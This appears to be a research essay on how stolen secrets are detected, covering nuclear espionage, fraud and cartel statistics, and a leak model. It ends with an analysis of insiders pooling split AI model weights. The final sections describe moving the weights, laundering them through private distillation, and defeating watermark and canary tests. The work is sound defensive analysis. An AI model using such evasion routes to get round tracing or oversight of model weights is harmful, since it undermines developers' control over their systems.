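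The date of the test seemed more suspicious, because American intelligence had named mid-1953 as the most likely time for a first Soviet bomb. At a closed hearing in October, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have found the best method without "a little assistance". He was right about the assistance, but most of the surprise came from bad forecasting. Espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr. Without it they would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still well ahead of the American forecast.

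Decrypted telegrams led investigators to Klaus Fuchs that same summer, and his confession established that he had given Moscow the design. Only people inside the Soviet programme could say with confidence whether its engineers had followed it.

Yuli Khariton, chief designer of the first Soviet atomic bomb, publicly acknowledged in 1992 and 1993, more than forty years after the bomb was tested, that it was a copy of the American design. He had seen intelligence sketches of the American weapon in the summer of 1945, The Independent reported. Stalin's government wanted a bomb quickly, and a design that had already worked was the safest choice. The Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951.

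By then, former Soviet intelligence officers were claiming much of the credit for the bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the idea that spies, rather than physicists, were responsible for it. Khariton had an interest in that argument because it concerned his own reputation. His admission that the design was copied is easier to believe because it went against that interest.

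### The W88 and Wen Ho Lee

The W88 is a compact hydrogen warhead that the United States developed for its Trident II submarine missiles. In a series of nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, China apparently tested warheads much smaller than its older ones. In 1995 some American weapons scientists began to suspect that China had used stolen designs. The same year, a stranger brought the CIA a secret Chinese document dated 1988 that contained design information on the W88 and some details of several other American warheads.

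The tests were weak evidence of theft. Seismographs can give a rough estimate of the force of an underground explosion, but they can't show the shape of the warhead or where the design came from. The document was much better evidence, because American analysts could compare it with the real design, and they concluded that it contained classified information. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the man who delivered it, for reasons that remain unclear. This made his story suspect, but the document still showed that China had accurate classified information.

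The Cox Report, published in May 1999 by a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox, accused China of stealing information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on long-range missiles. It claimed that this gave China design information on a par with America's own.

The intelligence agencies' damage assessment, completed a month earlier, was more cautious. The agencies agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic information on the W88, and that this had probably sped up its work. But they did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they thought its designers had more likely used the information to guide their own programme than to copy an American warhead. China had also learned from published material, contacts with foreign scientists and its own research, and the agencies could not say how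 much each source had contributed.

Some physicists thought even this gave too much weight to the idea that China had copied a warhead. In December 1999, Stanford University published a critique of the Cox Report in which Wolfgang Panofsky argued that the committee had not supported its larger claims about what China gained. Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first American hydrogen bomb, doubted that China would want to build American warheads when it had designs of its own.

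The history of the Chinese programme supports the sceptics. China exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while the United States took more than seven years. By 1992 Chinese scientists had almost three decades of testing behind them and far better computers than the Americans had used for their early compact warheads. They also knew that a small, powerful warhead was possible, because the United States had built some. This does not explain the classified details in the 1988 document, but it means the tests could have looked much the same without those details.

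Investigators still had to find out who had supplied those details. In 1996 the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, completed an inquiry that pointed to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American engineer at Los Alamos. Lee had worked on computer programs used to design warheads and had visited Beijing in 1986 and 1988. The FBI took over the case and focused on him for nearly three years. The Energy Department had him dismissed in March 1999, two days after the New York Times published an article on the suspected theft.

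Investigators did not properly search his office computer until then. They found that he had moved a large collection of secret weapons programs to an unprotected network and copied them onto portable tapes, some of which were missing. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling these files. The indictment alleged that he had meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country, but it did not accuse him of giving anything to China and did not cover the loss of the W88 information.

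Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In August 2000 an FBI agent admitted he had given the court incorrect testimony about Lee's supposed deceptions. The following month Lee pleaded guilty to one count and went free, while prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker apologised to him from the bench. Lee said he had made the tapes as backups and destroyed the missing ones, and the government never showed that anyone else had received them. He had broken important security rules, but the discovery of the tapes was not evidence that he was the source of the 1988 document.

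Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, reviewed the case for the Attorney General in 2000, and the government released parts of his report the next year. He found that the Energy Department's inquiry had misrepresented the views of the scientists who assessed the suspected theft. The inquiry had also treated Los Alamos as the likely source, although information about the W88 had gone to other laboratories, the armed forces and defence contractors. According to press reports, 548 addresses had received comparable details. The FBI could have discovered both problems by interviewing the scientists at the start, but it accepted the inquiry's conclusions.

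Bellows criticised the Justice Department for refusing a 1997 request to put Lee under electronic surveillance, and the FBI for failing to search Lee's computer sooner. He found no evidence that racial bias had led to the investigation, but Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said in a sworn statement that Lee's ethnicity had been a major factor.

### Missed thefts and false accusations

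The German navy missed a real theft because it accepted almost any possible innocent explanation. An owner can avoid this mistake by acting on weaker evidence, but will then suspect thefts that never happened. Suppose 10 of 100 foreign weapons programmes have used stolen designs. Eight of those 10 make surprisingly fast progress, but so do 18 of the 90 honest ones. An analyst who treats fast progress as proof of theft will catch eight thieves and wrongly accuse 18 honest programmes, so more than two thirds of his accusations will be false. He would do better to treat fast progress as a reason to look for documents, informants or distinctive features of the stolen design.

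Even good evidence of a theft may not help identify the thief. The Chinese document made it likely that somebody had passed on classified information about the W88 by 1988, but hundreds of people could have been the source. Investigators settled on one suspect without ruling out the others. The FBI was making much the same mistake in the same years, when it pursued Brian Kelley of the CIA while Robert Hanssen went on working at the bureau.

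Such a mistake also gives the real thief more time. The FBI did not widen the W88 investigation to the armed forces and contractors until September 1999, more than three years after the Energy Department's inquiry and at least eleven years after the information had reached China. Prosecutors have never charged anyone with supplying it.

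## How often each channel works, how long it takes and what is missed

Researchers can count only discovered thefts, and for most of those they depend on what the authorities chose to publish. Whoever supplied the W88 information, for example, is missing from every count of American spies because nobody has identified the person. The best figures cover American spies, hacked companies and fraud at work, but none of them separates all six channels.

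### How investigators caught 209 Americans

In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, written for a US Defense Department research centre, Herbig (2017) used public sources to examine 209 people who had committed espionage or related offences. She grouped them by when they began and noted every method of detection the sources mentioned.

| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
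|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Methods mentioned | 66 | 85 | 107 |
| Surveillance | 32% | 28% | 36% |
| Tip | 33% | 30% | 22% |
| Confession | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Offer for sale | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Telephone tap | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| Other | 23% | 12% | 17% |

The percentages are shares of the methods mentioned, not of the people, and one person can be counted under several methods. For example, Paul Hall, an American sailor who sent a warship's travel plans to a jihadist website, came to light through a disk seized in London, his old emails and a statement by his former roommate.

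Tips appear to have become less important mostly because of how the table counts methods. The sources mention 22 tips in the first group, 25 in the second and 24 in the third, for similar numbers of people. Tips fell as a share of all methods because the sources mention more methods per person in the latest group, including 38 instances of surveillance, up from 24. Herbig thinks the figures are of little use for judging changes over time.

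She also warns that the authorities usually withhold how they detected a spy, to protect their sources and methods. Any details that reach the public may be "vague, implied, or even doctored".

The table has no line for defectors or penetration agents, although *Treason 101* credits such sources with about half of the arrests of Americans with security clearances.

Both accounts can be right, because surveillance often begins with a lead from a foreign source. The FBI identified Robert Hanssen from a purchased KGB file, but it arrested him after watching him leave a package for the Russians. A researcher could accurately classify his case as surveillance. Researchers who rely on indictments would miss the foreign source in any case where the indictment described only the surveillance.

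The two sources also cover different people. In Herbig's latest group, 44 per cent had no current security clearance, and some had leaked to the press or broken export laws. An informant in a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to know about most of them. Surveillance can also work without a tip from such an informant. In the 1980s the FBI noticed a man called Jeffries visiting the Soviet Military Office, and its agents posed as Soviet officials to hear his offer.

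*Treason 101* does not publish the count behind its estimate of "about half", so outsiders cannot check it. It is a training text meant to deter cleared employees from spying, which is a reason to stress a danger that no spy can guard against. The estimate is still plausible, given how many of the most damaging spies were exposed by a defector or a purchased file.

### How long the spying lasted

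Herbig also recorded how long each person spied.

| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Of the three groups combined, 44 per cent never got started or spied for less than a year, and 27 per cent spied for at least five years.

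Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports similar results from an older database of 148 cases up to 1998. The authorities caught 47 per cent of the offenders within the first year, including the 26 per cent they stopped at the first attempt. *Treason 101* gives the two percentages side by side, so a reader could mistakenly add them to get 73.

Most of the spies caught quickly were amateurs. According to Fischer, investigators intercepted almost 40 per cent of volunteers before they could pass anything, but only 7 per cent of recruited spies. A volunteer has to approach a foreign government, often by calling or visiting an embassy that the FBI is watching, whereas a foreign service that recruits a spy can choose a safer place to meet him.

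Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers, from 37 to 18 per cent, heartening. Some of the fall may be real, but her data would show one even if nothing had changed. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone still spying undetected is missing from the data.

A simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose two people started spying every year from 1990 to 2015, and the authorities always caught one after a year and the other after ten years. By the end of 2015 they would have caught 25 of the first kind and 16 of the second. Long careers would make up 39 per cent of the known cases, although the true figure is half. The effect hardly changes the results for people who began before 1980, because they had at least 35 years in which to be discovered.

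The length of a spy's career also differs from the detection lag. Robert Lipka, a former NSA clerk, last had contact with Soviet intelligence 22 years before his arrest in 1996, according to *Treason 101*. His entry under "length of spying" would not include those 22 years.

Knowing the channel doesn't help much in predicting how long a theft takes to come to light. Defectors exposed Alan Nunn May within months but Larry Chin only after about thirty years. The use of a stolen design exposed Sinovel after 100 days and Iran after about 16 years.

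### Hacked companies and workplace fraud

Companies usually discover a computer intrusion much sooner than governments discover a spy. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

The victim noticed first in 52 per cent of the investigations. An outside body, such as the police or a security company, told the victim in 34 per cent, and the attackers did in the other 14 per cent.

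When attackers announced themselves, they were usually after a ransom, which they can't collect without telling the victim. In ransomware cases, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to copy secrets has good reason to stay hidden, and the median time to discovery for espionage was 122 days, almost nine times the overall median. It was also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false pretences.

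Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network, last much longer, averaging 393 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that intruders install it on network equipment that has little storage and cannot run the usual security software, so investigators find few traces. Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days, so a company that discovers an intruder on day 393 has lost the records of the first 303 days, including the break-in.

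The 122-day median covers only intrusions that somebody noticed and then paid Mandiant to investigate, so it excludes any that went unnoticed.

Fraud investigators rely more heavily on tips. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in which people cheated or stole from the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43 per cent of these frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

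The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone found it. Frauds found through surveillance or monitoring lasted a median of six months, compared with 24 months for those the police reported to the employer. Better monitoring probably explains some of this difference, but monitoring may also mainly catch simpler frauds, which would have come out early anyway.

Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. Senior people can overrule the controls meant to catch them, and their subordinates take a bigger risk by reporting them. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud found it after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one.

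Fraud is easier to notice than copying because money or goods go missing and the accounts may stop adding up. Only 5 per cent of the frauds lasted more than five years, while 27 per cent of the spying careers in Herbig's study lasted five years or more. The ACFE's figures are decent evidence that people inside and around an organisation notice and report wrongdoing, but 12 months would be a very optimistic estimate of how long a copied secret takes to come to light.

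### Thefts that nobody has found

All of these lags are underestimates because they leave out thefts that nobody has discovered. If 60 of 100 thefts eventually come to light, a researcher who studies those 60 will report the median lag as the time by which 30 had surfaced. The median for all 100 is the time by which 50 had surfaced, which may be decades later. If fewer than half ever surface, there is no median for the full set, though one can still be calculated for the discovered thefts.

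Histories of espionage have the opposite bias. Writers would usually rather cover a man who spied for 17 years than a sailor whom the FBI stopped at his first attempt, so the famous cases make it seem that discovered thefts took longer to come to light than they did.

The fraction of thefts that go undetected is harder to estimate, because nobody can count thefts that left no evidence. Investigators can estimate it best when they obtain a list of spies that the receiving organisation made for its own use, which includes people whom the secrets' owner had never suspected.

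In their 1999 book *Venona*, the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr list 349 citizens and residents of the United States who, according to the decrypted Venona telegrams, had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. They could name 171 of them. The other 178, just over half, appeared only under cover names. Researchers have since used Vassiliev's notebooks from the KGB archive to identify some of these people, but not all.

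This measures failed attribution, because the Americans knew that the people behind the cover names existed. The measure is rough. The KGB changed its cover names from time to time, so one person may appear in the list twice, perhaps once under his own name. Some of the 349 were couriers or casual contacts who stole nothing. Spies who appeared only in telegrams that the codebreakers never read are missing from both totals.

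The East German files better show what a capable security service can miss. A study like Herbig's, written in West Germany in 1988, would have left out nearly all of the 250 or so West Germans convicted after East Germany collapsed. The number of missed spies was certainly higher, because many other inquiries came too late for a prosecution or lacked evidence.

SIRA, the register of deliveries, offers a larger sample. Calculating the fraction of informants who went undetected would require checking each of its 2,968 scientific and technical informants against what West German counter-intelligence knew before 1990. The result would cover only one service's informants in one country, at a time when much of the stolen material was on paper.

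Two incomplete lists of spies can sometimes be enough to estimate how many are on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose defectors supply the names of 40 spies and decrypted messages contain the names of 30, with 12 on both lists. If the decrypts are a fair sample of all spies, the defectors named 12 of those 30, so they have named about 40 per cent of all spies. The total is then about 100, of whom 58 are on at least one list and 42 are on neither.

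However, the lists are not independent. The FBI often used defectors' statements to identify the people in the telegrams, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. A very active spy is more likely to appear on both lists, which has the same effect. A spy who never used telegrams and never met anyone who later defected had no chance of appearing on either list.

### What the cartel studies measured

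Economists face the same problem with cartels, in which competing companies secretly agree to raise prices. A cartel is like a plan to combine secret shares in some ways, because several organisations have to cooperate, few employees need to know, and customers see only higher prices, which might have an innocent explanation.

In 1991, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard published the best-known estimate of how often price-fixing is caught. They studied 184 cases that the US government brought between 1961 and 1988, and concluded that the probability of getting caught in a given year was at most 13 to 17 per cent. In 2008, Emmanuel Combe and colleagues applied a similar method to cartels that the European Commission had punished since 1969, and arrived at about 13 per cent.

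Neither group could observe undiscovered cartels, so they used the dates of the known ones. They assumed that cartels form at random times and that each has the same chance of ending in any year. If the known cartels lasted about seven years on average, that chance is roughly one in seven, or 14 per cent.

The discovery rate of 15 per cent a year applies only to the kind of cartel that the authorities eventually catch. At that rate, about 80 per cent of such cartels would come to light within ten years. Suppose there are 200 cartels, and half are so well hidden that nobody will ever find them. The other 100 each have a 15 per cent chance of discovery every year. Economists who study the discovered cartels will correctly calculate a rate of 15 per cent, but the authorities will catch only 15 of the 200 in the first year, or 7.5 per cent. After ten years about 80 will have come to light, which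 is 40 per cent of the total.

No one could tell from the dates of the 80 known cartels whether another 100 or another 1,000 were hidden. For this reason, Bryant and Eckard wrote "at most", and Combe and his colleagues also treated their figure as an upper limit.

Even a correct rate for cartels might not apply to stolen secrets. Since the 1990s, American and European authorities have offered immunity or large reductions in fines to cartel members who confess first, which gives each company a reason to betray the others. Someone who confesses to stealing a secret usually has to negotiate immunity individually, as Jerry Whitworth tried to do in anonymous letters to the FBI.

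### Grimes's model of how secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate the chance that a secret comes out from the number of people who know it. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. In its simplest form, the model is

P = 1 − exp(−pNt)

where P is the probability that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident.

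The expected number of leaks is pNt. If leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is exp(−pNt), so P, the chance of at least one, is 1 − exp(−pNt). When the expected number is 1, for example, P is 63 per cent.

Grimes used 1 − (1 − p)^N where the simple version has pN. The two are almost equal for small groups, but his version gives strange results for very large ones. His term can never exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year cannot rise above 63 per cent, even if a hundred million people know the secret.

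He estimated p from three real scandals. The first was PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis so that it could keep observing them. The third was the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, which Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist at the bureau, made public.

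| | People | Years until exposure | p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

To estimate p, he assumed that the chance of exposure was at least 50 per cent by the time each scandal broke. In the simple model, a 50 per cent chance means that pNt is 0.693, where N is the number of people and t is the number of years. For PRISM, dividing 0.693 by 30,000 people and 6 years gives a p of 3.85 in a million. His own version of the formula gives 4.09 in a million.

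He used the lowest of the three values in his calculations, because he wanted to be generous to the conspirators. The highest is 60 times as large, and the choice between them makes a huge difference. These are the chances of exposure within ten years under the simple formula:

| People who know | With the lowest p | With the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 18% | nearly 100% |

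For a secret known to 50 people, the model's estimates of the risk of exposure range from almost zero to one in eight. Grimes writes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but at his lowest value of p, 1,000 people have only a 4 per cent chance of exposure in ten years, and the chance takes about 170 years to reach 50 per cent.

The counts of people who knew each secret are the weakest part of the estimate. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls them complete guesswork. The 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the NSA, but perhaps only hundreds knew about the programme. Grimes acknowledges this and says he deliberately overestimated N so that p would be a lower limit. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be about a hundred times higher.

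But he also chose three secrets that came out, which inflates his estimate of p. If the NSA had ten programmes like PRISM and the other nine stayed secret for the same six years, there would have been one leak in 1.8 million person-years, or about 0.6 per million, a seventh of his estimate. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger, so the true value of p could be higher or lower than his.

Hagen (2022) points out more generally in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that no one can cite a secret that is still perfectly kept, however many there are. Exposed conspiracies therefore cannot show what share of all conspiracies fail. He also quotes the philosopher David Coady's observation that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose. For example, the Soviet Union already had its bomb when Klaus Fuchs confessed.

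The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. Grimes accounted for people who know a secret dying over time, but he calculated the chance of exposure by a given date as if only those still alive then had ever known it. In his example, 5,000 people share a secret, p is 5 in a million, and half of those remaining disappear every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret had come out rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then fell, but as Robbins pointed out, a secret that has come out cannot become secret again, so the chance should never fall.

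Readers raised the same problem in the *Reader Comments* (2016) of PLOS ONE, which published the paper. Grimes fixed it that March in *Correction* (2016) by adding up the risk from each moment, using the number of people alive at the time. With this correction, the chance of exposure in the example is about 20 per cent after 14 years and levels off at about 30 per cent. Results for a constant number of people did not change. He later used the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

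The correction did not affect his other assumptions, several of which fit the history of stolen secrets badly. He assumes that the dead cannot leak, but papers can outlive the people who wrote them, as the East German files did. He also assumes that leaks are independent of each other, although Snowden exposed many operations at once.

Above all, Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen objects that people often ignore or disbelieve those who talk. The FBI at first shelved Barbara Walker's account of her former husband's spying, and Crypto AG survived the public suspicions of the 1990s. For such cases, Grimes's p would have to be the chance that someone talks, has evidence and reaches a person willing to act on it.

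The model's central idea, that a secret becomes less safe as more people share it, is sensible, but the ACFE's fraud figures do not show the pattern it predicts. If each extra person added the same risk, frauds by three people should come to light about three times as fast as frauds by one. The ACFE found that the median time to detection was 12 months for frauds by one person, by two, and by three or more. These figures cover only discovered frauds, and the larger groups also stole much more. People who work together can also hide a fraud better, especially if one of them is supposed to check the accounts.

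## Which channels could expose pooled model weights

Suppose a developer has split a frontier model's weights among three hosting companies, so that rebuilding them takes all three shares. Four people at each company secretly agree to pool the shares. Each group copies its company's share, and then the groups meet and add the three copies together. The companies keep running the agreed protocol correctly, so the developer sees nothing unusual.

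Moving the files doesn't have to attract much attention. If the model has a trillion weights and each share uses eight bytes per weight, a share takes up eight terabytes, which fits on one disk drive. The rebuilt weights take up only about two terabytes. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the weights, and a few more would leave room for the calculations.

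The twelve would probably not keep the model to themselves. A company or state agency may have paid them for it, and would need engineers to install it and managers to approve its use. Perhaps 50 people would then know where the weights came from.

| Channel | What it needs | Does pooling supply it? | Likely lag | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors and penetration agents | Someone in the receiving organisation who reports to the owner's side | Quite possibly if a state agency has the weights, rarely if a company does | Months to decades | Possession, plus pooling and names if the source knew about them |
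| Decrypted messages | Messages about the pooling, a stored copy and a cipher that fails | Perhaps, but twelve people can meet in person | Usually years | Possession, pooling and names, if the messages discuss them |
| Seized records | Files that still exist, and somebody with the power to seize them | The weights have to be on somebody's disks, but written plans are optional | Years | Possession, plus pooling if the copied shares are there too |
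| Whistleblowers and leaks | Someone who knows, wants to talk and has proof | Yes, up to 50 people know | Weeks to decades | Possession, pooling and names, with documents |
| Tips, logs and searches | A tip, or traces on systems the owner can search | A tip is possible, but the owner's logs look normal | Unpredictable | Very little without the hosts' own logs, which might show who copied a share |
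| The receiving organisation's use | Answers or a product that the owner can examine | Only if outsiders can use the model | Days to months if it is on sale | Possession at most |

The lags are rough judgements based on the historical cases. They apply only if a channel exposes something, and any of these channels may expose nothing.

### When the weights turn up elsewhere

A developer that finds its weights on a stranger's server has proved that the stranger has them, but not that the three hosts pooled their shares. Somebody could have copied the whole file from the developer, which had it before splitting it and may well have kept a copy. An outsider could also have broken into all three hosts and taken the shares without anyone there agreeing to it.

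Theft from the developer is a serious possibility, given the gaps in AI companies' security that Gupta describes. Suppose, for illustration, that over a model's life the chance of such a theft is 6 per cent and the chance of pooling is 2 per cent. If the weights then turn up elsewhere, and no other explanation is likely, the odds are three to one that they were stolen from the developer. The developer would need some estimate of both chances before it accused its hosts.

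The developer could make a stolen file easier to trace by making the copy it splits slightly different from every other copy. Just before splitting the weights, it could make tiny random changes to many thousands of them and keep a list of the changes, then delete the altered file after the split. A stolen file with the same changes would almost certainly have come from the shares, unless somebody took the altered file before the developer deleted it. The developer would need many such changes because the hosts could add random changes to hide them. It would also need the stolen file, because such small changes would rarely show in the model's answers.

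Even a marked file would not identify the people responsible. If rebuilding takes all three shares, the file would at least point to someone at each host, or to intruders who had reached all three. If any two shares are enough, the rebuilt file is the same whichever two are used. Two guilty hosts could then blame each other and the innocent third, which could not clear itself with the file alone.

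### Fifty people over ten years

The simple version of Grimes's model roughly estimates the risk as 1 − exp(−pNt), where p is each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret. For 50 people (N) over ten years (t), Nt is 500.

If p is 0.000004, close to Grimes's lowest value, the chance of exposure is about 0.2 per cent. If p is 0.005, or one leak for every 200 person-years, the expected number of leaks is 2.5 and the chance of exposure is about 92 per cent.

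Neither value comes from people in the twelve's position. The NSA staff behind Grimes's figure had their government's approval, whereas the twelve know they have broken a contract and probably the law. That might make them more likely to talk, out of guilt or to get immunity, or less likely, because talking would mean confessing. The value of 0.005 is only an illustration. Measuring the true value would require counting the groups that had pooled shares, including those nobody had caught, and no such group is publicly known.

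The 50 people also differ in how much they risk by reporting the theft. An engineer who joins the receiving organisation two years later and works out where the model came from has done nothing wrong yet, so he can report it at much less risk than one of the twelve.

Leaks are also not independent of one another. If one host goes bankrupt or the police arrest one participant, the others may rush to confess before somebody names them. But if the organiser has chosen discreet people and paid them well, they may all keep quiet.

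Suppose the developer thinks the group is equally likely to be very discreet, with a p of 0.000004, or fairly leaky, with a p of 0.005. The chance of exposure within ten years is then the average of 0.2 and 92 per cent, or 46 per cent. Averaging the two values of p before applying the formula would give 71 per cent, which is much too high because it ignores the possibility that the whole group is discreet.

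How much the developer can infer from silence depends on how prone to leaks it thinks such a group would be. If it starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that its hosts have pooled their shares, and ten years pass without any evidence, its suspicion should fall to 2 per cent if it is sure the group would be leaky, stay at almost exactly 20 per cent if it is sure the group would be discreet, and fall to about 12 per cent if it thinks the two equally likely. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats and AI, warns that organisations tend to underestimate covert insiders because they mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. A developer that feels reassured by a few quiet years is probably making that mistake, unless it has some reason to think its hosts' staff would talk.

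### A seller, a private user and a state agency

If a company sells access to the rebuilt model, outsiders can query it, including the developer's own staff. Users suspected within days that the leaked "Miqu" model came from Mistral.

The seller would also have to explain how it came to have a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 people credited with OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 with Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 with Google's Gemini. A company with no such team and no record of a large training run would look suspicious, much as Iran did when it had working centrifuges but no history of failed prototypes. An established AI developer could more easily pass the model off as its own next release.

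A company that keeps the model for internal use avoids most of these questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that secret internal models are harder to monitor than those a company offers to outsiders. People outside the company see only the results, such as better software or faster research, which could have many causes. The main risk of exposure comes from the company's staff. Anyone who uses the model every day may wonder why it has no name and who trained it, and employees change jobs and talk to former colleagues.

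A state agency can classify the model's origin, vet its users and prosecute anyone who talks. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says the most sophisticated cyber-espionage organisations have more than 1,000 staff. Most of these staff could use a stolen model without learning about the shares. British reports once concealed codebreaking in a similar way, by attributing the results to an invented agent.

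But such an agency is a target for foreign intelligence services, which are less likely to have sources at an ordinary software company. It also tends to keep files. If the theft came to light, it would probably be through a defector or a recruited officer. The foreign government that learned of it might say nothing for years to protect the source.

### Distillation as another explanation

Long before anyone finds the weights, the developer may notice that a competitor's model resembles its own. The resemblance is weak evidence of theft, because distillation (training a model on another model's answers) can also produce it.

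In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies believe that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have sent millions of requests to models such as Claude and GPT since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly collected billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models.

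The accusations come from one side of a political and commercial rivalry, but American developers had reported similar activity earlier in the year. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that Anthropic found more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed the activity to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

A distilled model can pick up very specific habits. DeepSeek's model often told users that it was ChatGPT, according to America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. The institute, an advocacy group that is very critical of China, attributes this to training on OpenAI's answers, although it could look like a sign of stolen weights. A model might also learn to call itself ChatGPT without deliberate distillation, because the internet contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote.

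Unexpectedly good performance is also weak evidence that weights were stolen. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A competitor could also have learned how to train models more efficiently. RAND warns that such methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and could save a rival years of work.

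Suppose 2 of 200 competing models run on stolen weights and another 40 were made by distillation. A test of writing style flags both stolen models, 30 of the distilled ones and 2 of the other 158. Only 2 of the 34 flagged models, or about 6 per cent, are stolen. If none of the models had been distilled, the test would flag the two stolen models and two or three others, so nearly half of the flagged models would be stolen.

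Some tests could distinguish a distilled model from one that contains the original weights. The agencies advise developers to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, for example by making the style inconsistent. A model trained on those answers may pick up the alterations, whereas the original weights would not contain them. The developer could also teach its model a private response to a nonsense phrase and make sure neither ever appeared in customers' traffic. A distiller could not have collected the response, so a competitor's model that gave it would probably contain the weights.

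The receiving organisation could defeat both tests by distilling the stolen model on its own machines. It would train a second model on the stolen model's answers, then delete the stolen one. The new model would not contain the original weights, and the developer's servers would have no record of the requests. If the developer complained, the organisation could claim that it had distilled the model through ordinary accounts, which would be embarrassing but probably less serious than admitting it had stolen weights.

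### What the search for secret AI projects offers

Several researchers have recently studied how governments could detect secret AI projects that break an international agreement. Much of this work concerns secret training, which takes far more hardware than running a stolen model.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres by their distinctive cooling equipment if they use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and has no noticeable external cooling. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the rebuilt model in the three-host case needs only a few dozen chips, and the hosting companies wouldn't need to hide them because they already own data centres.

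Tracking chips would not help much either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. It thinks a state that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Stolen weights might shorten that considerably, because the state would not have to train its first model. In its *Plan A* research agenda, the group lists weight theft and the gains from distillation as open questions, and it acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

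That leaves people as the main source of evidence. Baker and colleagues examine whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, all of which depend on large groups struggling to collude without a leak. They warn that these methods may fail against a small, well-vetted group under surveillance. A group of twelve is small even compared with the model teams they counted. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs.

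*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint. It nevertheless lists 28 possible measures, several of which developers could adapt for use with hosts.

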